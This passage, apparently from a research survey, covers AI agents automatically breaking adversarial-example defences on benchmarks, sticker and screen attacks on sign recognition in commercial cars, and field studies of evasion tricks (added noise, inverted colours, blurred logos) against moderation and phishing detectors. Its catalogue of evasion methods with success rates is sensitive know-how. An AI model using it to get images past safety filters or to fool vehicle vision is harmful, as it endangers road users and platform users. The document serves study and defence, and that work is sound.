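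The agent usually failed to make the gradient available when a defence contained a step without an obvious substitute, which is the problem Yao and colleagues built their library to address. In one case, the agent invented a gradient that was just the sum of the pixel values, which gives no information about how to fool the model.

An attack succeeds only if all four steps work, so its success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the steps in 61%, 71%, 59% and 85% of the attempts that reached them, which gives about 22% overall. If each step worked 90% of the time, the overall rate would be 66%. Fairly ordinary gains in programming ability could therefore raise the success rate considerably.

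### Why the teaching versions are easier

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the code in research projects, where the weak point may be buried among a thousand irrelevant lines. The code's age also matters. In March, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes were therefore all among the other 35 defences, a success rate of 31% for that group.

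The code probably does not explain the whole gap. The course's defences are meant for students to break, while some of the published ones are hard for anyone to break. One of these, a form of adversarial training called AWP, classifies 85.9% of unaltered images correctly, so it counts as broken only if an attack lowers its accuracy below 43%. The best agent in March lowered it to 61.1%. A³, a specialised tool, had lowered the accuracy of a version of the same defence to 60.0% after more than 11 hours of searching. The agent did about as well, but the benchmark counts its result as a failure. If ten of the 51 defences were this hard to break, a number chosen only for illustration, the best ensemble would have broken about 46% of the other 41.

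Some of the working implementations do not represent their defences well. One classified only 8.9% of images correctly before any attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of the defences, so an agent's success does not prove that the original defence is broken.

### Whether the agents remembered the answers

Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the language models' training data may have included those attacks. Repeating a published attack is weaker evidence of how an agent would handle a new defence than working out the attack independently.

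Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry much, which were that success rates were low and that giving the agent the published attack paper did not significantly improve them. The first reason is weaker now that the best success rate has risen from 21% to 37%. The second may not hold for newer models, which could be better at turning a paper into working code.

Individual results are mixed. Four of the language models broke a defence called k-winners-take-all, which experts had broken in 2020. Experts had also reduced the accuracy of another defence, from 2019, to 0%, but the best agent in March only lowered it from 49.1% to 36.4%. Every agent broke BAARD, a more recent defence from 2023. A fairer test would use defences published after the models were trained, and new ones appear often enough to make this possible.

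### Cost and newer models

Running the agent cost $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, according to the preprint. At a success rate of 13%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $4 per published defence broken. In the first section's invented example, changing the model after every 100 attempts kept the attacker's cost at $20.20 per success. If an agent cut the cost of adapting the attack from $1,000 to $4, the cost per success would fall to $0.28, and frequent model changes would do little to deter attackers.

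This holds only if the attacker has the defence's code, as with an open model or a published filter. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had full access to what they attacked, but they would have much less access to a company's private filter. The defender can also run the same agent before releasing a change. Commercial code is usually tidier than research code but can be hundreds of times longer, so an agent's success on one is not a good guide to its success on the other.

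All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no AutoAdvExBench results appear to have been published for models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published defences as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about a year earlier, so 37% is probably too low for current agents, though how much too low won't be known until they are tested.

### Agents that improve the algorithm itself

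*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents improved on existing attack algorithms for language models, mostly by recombining and tuning known methods, and that they did much worse without a library of those methods.

There are some reasons to expect the same for images. The library is large, with more than a hundred transfer attacks in the 2026 benchmark alone, and a program can score each new attack without human help. Researchers have also often compared new attacks with weak ones, which suggests that some good combinations remain untried.

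A better search method can help a lot in attacks on language models, because the attack has to choose words from a fixed vocabulary and the gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try. In attacks on images, pixel values can change almost continuously, and PGD already fools an undefended classifier nearly every time if the attacker has the model. The room for improvement is mostly in attacks on defended models and on models the attacker can't see. An agent could look for better transfer attacks by testing them on models it never uses as surrogates, though it might then find an attack that works on those models and few others.

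*DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to automate running an attack that people designed. The model turns a written instruction into a perturbation for an image, and a single system handles both targeted and untargeted attacks. As with the generator attacks described earlier, the attacker has to do the training beforehand.

### Searching for failures that look natural

Software can also search for images to use in copy-and-paste attacks, in which an attacker inserts one natural image into another so that a classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced SNAFUE, a program that uses embeddings to do this at the scale of ImageNet. According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful ImageNet attacks known from earlier papers without human help.

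These attacks are much easier between related classes than between unrelated ones, such as a fish and a lorry. In 2023, no known natural image could make a classifier assign pictures of any class to one chosen class, as a universal perturbation can. The attacker may therefore need a new search for each pair of classes, although the search is automatic.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that investigates what a classifier relies on. It can fetch the photographs the classifier scores highest, edit them using written instructions and see how the scores change. For example, if a classifier needed snow in the background to recognise a wolf, the agent could discover this by removing the snow. A developer would want to fix such a weakness, which an attacker could exploit with an ordinary photograph.

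Image generators allow a wider search. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) credits DiffAttack as the first to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. DiffAttack converts a photograph into the generator's internal code, changes the code to raise the classifier's loss, and converts it back into a picture. An extra term in the loss preserves the photograph's structure.

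*NatADiff* (2025) steers the generator towards pictures that combine features of the right class and the wrong one. It reports about the same white-box success as the best existing methods but significantly better transfer to other models, which makes sense if different models rely on the same features. However, a picture halfway between two classes may confuse people as well, in which case the model hasn't clearly made a mistake. A small perturbation budget mostly prevents this problem, but a generator has no such limit, so somebody has to check what each picture shows.

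*VLTest* (2026) automates that check for vision-language models. Before testing a model, it makes variants of an image and a question and filters out those that would probably change the correct answer. It changes the image and the text separately, then together, to find failures that depend on the combination. The filters are pretrained models, so they will sometimes be wrong. *FuzzingRL* (2026) generates questions that test 24 abilities and counts a failure when, for example, a model answers the same question differently after it is reworded.

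Failures found this way are most useful to an attacker who can choose among many pictures. Someone who needs one particular picture to get past a filter still has to alter that picture.

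## Tests with printed patterns, cameras and commercial cars

Most of the attacks so far gave the model an image file whose pixel values the attacker had chosen. A car gets its images from its own camera, so an attacker on the street can only change something the camera sees, such as a road sign. Even if a printed pattern fools the model in some frames, the car may behave correctly because its software combines many frames before it reacts.

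### What a camera does to a pattern

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to physical attacks. The distance and angle to a sign change constantly as a car approaches. The attacker cannot alter the background. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and a camera may not register very small changes.

Distance alone makes most fine-grained noise too fine for a camera to resolve. An object of width w at distance d covers about f·w/d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 110-degree horizontal view has an f of about 672. A sign 75 cm wide then covers about 100 pixels at 5 m but only 17 at 30 m, where each pixel averages about 4.5 cm of the sign, so light and dark specks a few millimetres wide would blend into grey.

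The usual remedy is to optimise one pattern over many views at once, a method known as expectation over transformation. The program takes real or simulated images xᵢ of the object from different distances and angles and in different light. It then looks for the pattern δ that minimises

average over all views i of L( xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ), target label )

where Tᵢ shrinks and tilts the pattern to match view i. A pattern that works only from straight ahead gets a poor average, so the search favours coarse, high-contrast shapes that are still visible from further away. With 100 views per step, each step takes 100 gradient calculations instead of one, but the attacker pays for them only once per pattern.

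Eykholt and colleagues added a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and a penalty for colours a printer cannot produce. They used photographs of real signs as well as simulated views, because a simulation can miss physical effects.

### From printed photographs to patches

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first test of this kind in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed ordinary and altered photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages in normal indoor light with a phone held by hand roughly straight above them. A program cropped each picture and passed it to Inception v3, the classifier whose parameters they had used to make the alterations.

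Kurakin and colleagues measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly once they are printed and photographed. If 90 images fool the classifier as files and 30 of them no longer do so after printing and photographing, the rate is 33%. They reported that a large fraction of their images still fooled the classifier, although no pixel value had changed by more than 16/255.

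Attacks that weren't designed to survive printing and photographing did worse in a later repeat, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). Printing destroyed the perturbations made by ordinary FGSM and PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. The attacks worked again when their loss was calculated from the classifier's output after the print-and-camera step, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The two studies used different phones, and probably different printers, which may explain the disagreement. An attacker therefore can't rely on ordinary perturbations surviving the process.

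In 2017, Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their adversarial patch covers only a small part of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) calls the patch universal because the designer optimises it to produce one chosen label at any position in any image. It is the printable counterpart of a universal perturbation. Anyone with the file can print it and place it next to a different object without repeating the optimisation.

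### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for one object, a stop sign. They computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in the most vulnerable places. They then put a few black and white rectangles in those places and optimised again. The result looked like graffiti, and a classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45".

Against one research classifier, the stickers succeeded in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Against another, trained on German road signs, they succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the moving-car frames. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew their parameters. Shepherd, reviewing this work in *Three Paper Thursday*, adds that they had altered both training datasets without explaining exactly how, which makes the experiment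 hard to reproduce.

The classifiers also had an easier task than a car does, because each received an image already cropped to the sign, while a car's detector must first find the sign in the street. Lu and colleagues ran Eykholt's pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO9000 and Faster R-CNN, and according to Shepherd the stickers never produced the attackers' chosen label. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a YOLO detector, so the failure showed only that stickers made for a classifier did not work on detectors.

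Printed patterns still work on newer research classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the researchers stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real 35 mph sign, then tested four classifiers on photographs taken from four distances. Ordinary versions of the classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. This was a transfer attack, because the bars had been prepared on other models. However, all 16 cases involved the same sign at less than 5 m.

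### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars. They presented the results at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and called the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

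The researchers chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from models they had not been built for: Eykholt's RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None of the code was public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original teams. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the published results), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

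For each attack, the researchers made one version using YOLO v5 and another using Faster R-CNN, and printed stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting at least about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The two surrogate models, three attacks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

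| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations with any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 30 | 2 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and two worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from C2, one with RP2 stickers made on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB stickers made on YOLO v5. C2 recognised the altered speed-limit sign every time. FTE had the best published transfer rate and had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

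The successes were all on one function of one car, so an attacker cannot treat 6.67% as the chance that any given attempt will work. This is the weakness in the first section's cost formula. An attacker who tried six stickers could find one that hides stop signs from C2, but none of them would have fooled C4.

Three runs per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The general pattern is much more certain than the result for any single combination, since it rests on 90 drives.

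Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. A brand may use different systems in different models.

UC Irvine (2025), the lead researchers' university, announced that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The study's test on four cars covered only attacks that hide signs. Its evidence for attacks that make nonexistent signs appear comes from research models.

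### How a car stores a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars, unlike the research models, kept signs in memory after they were out of view. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, and C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so C2, C3 and C4 seem to use a different method, storing the sign's type and position until they have passed it.

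This makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose the approach to a sign contains k separate moments, each long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. Suppose also that the attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, it has to work every time, so the chance is

pᵏ

To invent a sign, it has to work only once, so the chance is

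1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success at each moment (p) | Hides a sign, k = 5 | Hides a sign, k = 20 | Invents a sign, k = 5 | Invents a sign, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | almost never | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 97% | almost always |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost always | almost always |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | almost always | almost always |

Over 20 independent moments in an approach, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time will hide it at all 20 on only 12% of approaches, while an attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time will succeed at least once on 88% of them. A paper that reports only the average success per frame would rank these two attacks in the wrong order.

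The number of moments depends on the car's speed and on how long it must see a sign to store it. At 25 mph, a car covers 30 m in about 2.7 seconds. If it needs a full second, there are about three moments, but if one frame from a 20-frame-per-second camera is enough, there are 54. The parking experiment shows that one second is enough, but does not show whether a shorter time would be.

Wang, Xie and colleagues printed stop-sign stickers, measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 m, and applied a version of this model to them. Their version lets p vary with distance and averages over several speeds and storage times. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

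| Hiding attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can be ruined by failing over a single stretch of road, because the car stores a sign once it has seen it. The white-box RP2 stickers worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where the car would have seen and stored the sign. For attacks that make a car see a sign that isn't there, SIB's estimated success rate, accounting for memory, was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in the transfer test. These rates are troubling, but nobody has checked them on a comparable set of commercial cars.

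The formulas assume that each moment is independent, which is wrong for a camera filming the same sign in the same light. If a sticker works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, it works either on the whole approach or not at all, and the chance of hiding the sign is p. In real attacks, that chance should fall between p and pᵏ, and the chance of inventing a sign should also be lower than the formula gives.

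The results for C2 suggest the same thing. At 5 mph, the car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, which gives it at least 22 moments to detect the sign. If a sticker hid the sign at each moment with an independent probability of p = 0.9, it would hide the sign for a whole approach about 10% of the time, and for three approaches in a row only about 0.1% of the time. Two stickers hid the sign on three approaches in a row, so they must have either worked in almost every frame or failed only under conditions that did not occur in the tests.

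Memory does not fully explain the low success rate. C1 has no memory, so hiding a sign from it should have been easiest, but no attack worked on it. The only car that any attack fooled was C2, which has memory. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably matter more. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks which made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect a driving system with tracking, planning and control.

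If a manufacturer made its cars store a sign only after several detections, attackers would find it harder to invent signs but easier to hide real ones. Suppose a car needed at least five detections in 20 independent moments. An attack with p = 0.1 would then invent a sign on 4% of approaches instead of 88%, but an attack with p = 0.9 would hide a real sign on 96% of approaches instead of 12%. A map of known signs might help with both problems by giving the car a second source of information.

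### Screens and camouflage

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using a screen, whose image can change as a car approaches, unlike a printed sticker. The attacker mounts the screen on the back of their own vehicle and drives about 12 m ahead of a self-driving car, aiming to lead it to a destination they choose without causing a crash.

The attack program, JackZebra, prepares five patches, each meant to produce a different steering angle between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right. While optimising a patch, it searches for changes to the background and the navigation signals that would make the patch fail, so that the finished patch also works in bad conditions. On the road, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim's position. If the victim starts to drift back to its own route, the program switches to a patch that steers it away more strongly.

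In a driving simulator, JackZebra led each of two driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one junction but only 20 of 26 on routes with three, since every junction gives the victim another chance to leave the attacker's route. When one route was simulated in 14 kinds of weather and light, the victim failed to follow the whole route in three of them, because rain blurred the patch or sunlight changed its colours.

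The evidence that attacks transfer between models is much narrower. Sun and colleagues prepared patches on one version of a driving model called TCP and tried them on two other versions over four routes. One version followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other covered between 79% and 100% of it. All three versions extract features from the camera image with the same design of visual backbone, ResNet-34. The result therefore gives little evidence about a car with a different vision system, and it fits the earlier finding that attacks on vision-language models carried over only between closely related models.

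The physical test used a toy car on an indoor track, with the patches displayed on a phone screen. The car steered an average of 20.5 degrees to the left with the left patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right patch, compared with 1.4 degrees without a patch. This shows that the patches can work through a real camera, but the test conditions were very different from traffic.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) also attacked sign classifiers without using paper. They displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which many cameras record but people cannot see, and report high success rates against 12 classifiers at distances of up to 20 m. The attacker can switch the display on remotely, but has to build a device for each sign and install it there.

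Camouflage covers the whole object, so it can work from all sides. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) optimised a pattern for a computer model of an SUV and found that it still worked well on a sports car and a minibus. On a physical 1:18 scale model, the camouflage succeeded between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of vision model attacked. These rates were lower than in the simulator, which did not reproduce the real scenes exactly.

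### Stripes and stereo cameras

All these patterns exploit what a network has learned. Stereo cameras have a weakness that comes from geometry, which could make an attack on them easier to reuse. A stereo system finds the same point in two images taken side by side and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

Z = f · B / s

where B is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. A repeated pattern gives the system several points that look the same. If f · B is 120 and the true shift is 12 pixels, the object is 10 m away. But if the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 match just as well, and they correspond to distances of 15 m and 7.5 m.

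In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* announced a study of this problem, due to appear at the security conference ACM CCS in November. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system of the car behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement shows that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rates.

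Earlier studies suggest that the details of the pattern matter. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plain repeated pattern had almost no effect, and the system estimated that an object 7 m away was at 7.1 m. Repeated textures separated by gaps worked better. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched over simple pattern types instead of individual pixels. The patterns it found for different models had similar structures, with repeated blocks and many hollow areas, and they transferred well to models not used in the search.

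This may be the most reusable kind of physical attack, since the attacker needs neither a surrogate network nor a copy of the victim's. It may also be easier to fix in the vision software itself. The Florida team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. Such a fix would also prevent accidents, because fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

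### Copying a print and placing it

A printed pattern is easy to copy, but someone has to put up each copy. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that most physical attacks require the attacker to alter every object they want the model to misread. Its attack instead puts a sticker with small dots on the camera. One sticker can affect everything that camera sees, but the attacker needs access to each camera.

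In the cost formula, the fixed cost F includes the search for a pattern and any test drives. The marginal cost m includes paper, labour and the risk of getting caught. Suppose a sticker costs $5 to print and $45 to put up, both invented figures. A thousand stickers would cost $50,000, and halving the price of printing would save only 5% of that.

The cost per affected car can still be low. If 2,000 cars pass each day and 5% of them are a vulnerable model, the $50 sticker reaches 100 vulnerable cars on its first day, at $0.50 each. But an attacker could not easily choose which cars. JackZebra targets one chosen victim, but it ties up a vehicle with a screen and sensors for the whole journey.

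Someone avoiding cameras can carry a pattern with them, so a pattern applied once may work at many locations. According to Money.it's *Le auto invisibili sono possibili?*, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in printed stickers and showed at the 2026 DEF CON conference that surveillance software failed to detect it. The demonstration was not peer-reviewed, and Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, says only that his patterns can hinder some algorithms.

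A smaller print takes less work but may be illegal. The Florida engineer Benn Jordan made a number-plate sticker with small dots that he says confuses AI cameras while people can still read the plate. The sticker is illegal in both Florida and Greece, according to in.gr's *Υπάρχει τρόπος να ξεγελάσει κανείς τις ΑΙ κάμερες στους δρόμους;* (2026). The driver takes that legal risk on every journey, and a police officer could notice the sticker without knowing anything about machine vision.

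## What attackers and practitioners are seen to do

Researchers, security specialists and hobbyists carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, to find out what was possible. Spammers and fraudsters also need to get pictures past automatic filters, and some of those pictures stay online long enough for researchers to collect. Their makers mostly used ordinary editing tricks. The field studies below identified no images that an attacker had made by following a gradient, although such images are hard to recognise.

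### Altered pictures in illicit adverts

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected about 4 million images from popular posts on two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. They were looking for pornographic pictures that carried an advert and that someone had altered to get past a filter.

Their program kept only images containing text or a QR code, since an advert needs to give customers a way to get in touch. It then found the people in each picture and checked each person separately. Some part of the picture usually remains recognisable, because an advertiser who hides everything sexual loses the audience. Finally, it ran four widely available detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 pictures that at least one of them had missed.

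| Trick | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined tricks, and 816 pictures had at least three.

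All four detectors missed 35.6% of the pictures. This figure makes the detectors look worse than they were, because the collection left out every picture that all four caught. It also left out anything the platforms had already blocked. The table therefore shows which tricks were common among the pictures that remained, but not how often each trick worked.

Yuan and colleagues also searched for pictures with barely visible changes that all four detectors had missed, and found none. To test their search program, they used a strong gradient attack to make 200 adversarial examples for Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector passed all 200 as harmless, but the program caught 196. The failed search is therefore good evidence that such images were rare in popular posts on those two platforms in 2018. But the test used only one attack on one detector, and an image built to fool several detectors might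 have been harder to catch.

The advertisers reused their material heavily. They posted one picture 4,171 times from 251 accounts. The largest campaign ran for three months and used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts. Of those pictures, 1,238 were variants of one original with different noise, blur, colours or covered areas. Making that many variants by hand would be tedious, so the advertisers probably used software to vary the pictures automatically, without optimisation.

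*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Lyu, 2023) lists 21 rules for evading moderation, drawn from 5,000 toxic posts on Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba. They include ways of putting abusive text into an image so that a text filter won't read it. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) describe people who lay harmless pictures or patterns over banned images, and call this a more common threat than small pixel perturbations. Several of these researchers worked in Google's ad-safety team, so they were well placed to judge which threat is more common.

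### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors take a screenshot of a page and compare its logo and layout with those of known brands. The phisher has to keep the page convincing to a person while preventing the detector from recognising the brand.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that combines several image classifiers, focusing on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of the uncertain screenshots, stopping once they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the other screenshots they reviewed differed from the detector's training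 data, for example because a company had a new logo.

| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have been doing that for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably didn't use gradient calculations to make the pages, but acknowledged that nobody could be certain without asking the attackers.

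A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not be in the sample. The reviewers also chose their candidates by eye, which is an unreliable way to find changes designed to be invisible. Even if they could have recognised every computed perturbation, finding none in 100 pages would be compatible with a true share of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the 100 pages may not be evasions at all, since a phisher can blur a logo by copying it carelessly.

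In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages reported to an industry body between July 2021 and July 2023, and analysed 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some phishers had removed a login form that the detector looked for, and others had recoloured or deleted a logo. One had written "facebook" in capitals and in a different font. Some pages resembled harmless sites in the detectors' internal representations, but a phisher could produce that resemblance by trial and error or by luck.

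Many phishing pages escaped detection without any trick. The detector Phishpedia caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88.0% after Ji and colleagues added newer versions of the logos. Even with those logos added, it caught only 70.5% of all the pages, which included imitations of brands not on the list. A phisher can therefore make detection less likely without altering any image, by imitating a company that isn't on the detector's list.

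### Identity checks and incident databases

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both real attacks and researchers' exercises. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews four cases, three of which were carried out by researchers. They found leaked code and passwords at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, evaded an email filter, and evaded their own company's malware detector.

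The fourth was a real fraud. In 2018, two people in China took high-definition photographs of strangers and animated them with a deepfake app. They used a modified phone that bypassed its own camera and sent the result straight to the tax system's face-recognition software. Their shell company then used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* counts the case as adversarial evasion, although of a brute-force kind. It differs from the usual adversarial example because the fake faces were lifelike and would probably have fooled a person too. Because the phone bypassed its camera, the fraudsters did not need a pattern that would still work when captured by one.

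Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare. The search could miss the tax fraud if it was reported as a deepfake, and a platform that deletes an altered picture has little reason to report it. The counts are also four years old.

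### The same tricks tested on moderation services in 2026

The advertisers' methods date from 2018, and moderation services have changed since then. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple edits still work on services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. This was a research demonstration, not an observed attack. The researchers altered 1,000 pornographic images without using a surrogate model or any feedback from the services. They counted an edit as successful if a service flagged the original image but passed the altered one.

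| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white specks | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The researchers set the specks to the highest strength that kept each image's similarity to the original at 0.6 or more, where 1 means identical. The damage is obvious at that strength, but an advertiser may not mind.

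Results also depended on the kind of picture. In a more varied set of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, inverting the colours got 34.7% past OpenAI's service, which was least reliable on self-harm.

If the specks work on 30% of pictures, an attacker needs about 3.3 uploads per success, of which about 2.3 are flagged. That may be good enough for someone with many pictures and accounts. Optimised perturbations can also work on current products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used them to get pictures past the moderation of commercial vision-language models, but this was also a demonstration.

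### Facebook's layers of defence

Alecci and colleagues sent each test image directly to a moderation service, but on a large platform an image classifier is only one of several obstacles an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook handles an attacker who wants to post a pornographic picture that lures people to a link.

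1. The *automation* layer looks for bots and scripts. It also blocks the rapid, repeated uploads that a query attack needs.
2. The *access* layer checks whether the account or login is legitimate, because spammers tend to use fake or stolen ones.
3. The *activity* layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast or contacting people in a pattern that ordinary users don't follow.
4. The *application* layer examines the content itself. This is where the nudity detector works.

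The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can limit how much it posts. Facebook then decides in a separate step whether to ban the user, remove the picture, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. An attacker who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same picture may get different responses at different times, so a query attack doesn't get the reliable feedback it depends on.

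Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four layers independently stops half of all attempts, so about 6% get through. A perfect adversarial example would always pass the last layer, but that would raise the overall success rate only to 12.5%. Accounts good enough to always pass one of the other layers would raise it by the same amount.

This is the company's own description, and it doesn't measure how much each layer stops. Its general point agrees with the tests on commercial cars, where stickers that fooled a detector mostly failed against the complete system. However, simple tricks still confused the commercial phishing detector, which also had several components.

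### Why building the tool may cost more than the optimisation

Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter discussion that began when Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not its first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the team's head, argued that people should think about cybercrime as a business. In his view, the expense lies in building a tool that can produce many different attacks with "no obvious watermarks" (shared features by which a defender could recognise them all), rather than in the optimisation behind an adversarial example.

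Berlin bet that if someone used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours, and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. Such blocking would limit N in the cost formula, the number of attempts over which the attacker can spread the fixed cost F. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool costs $20,000 to build, each attempt costs $0.10 and half of the attempts succeed.

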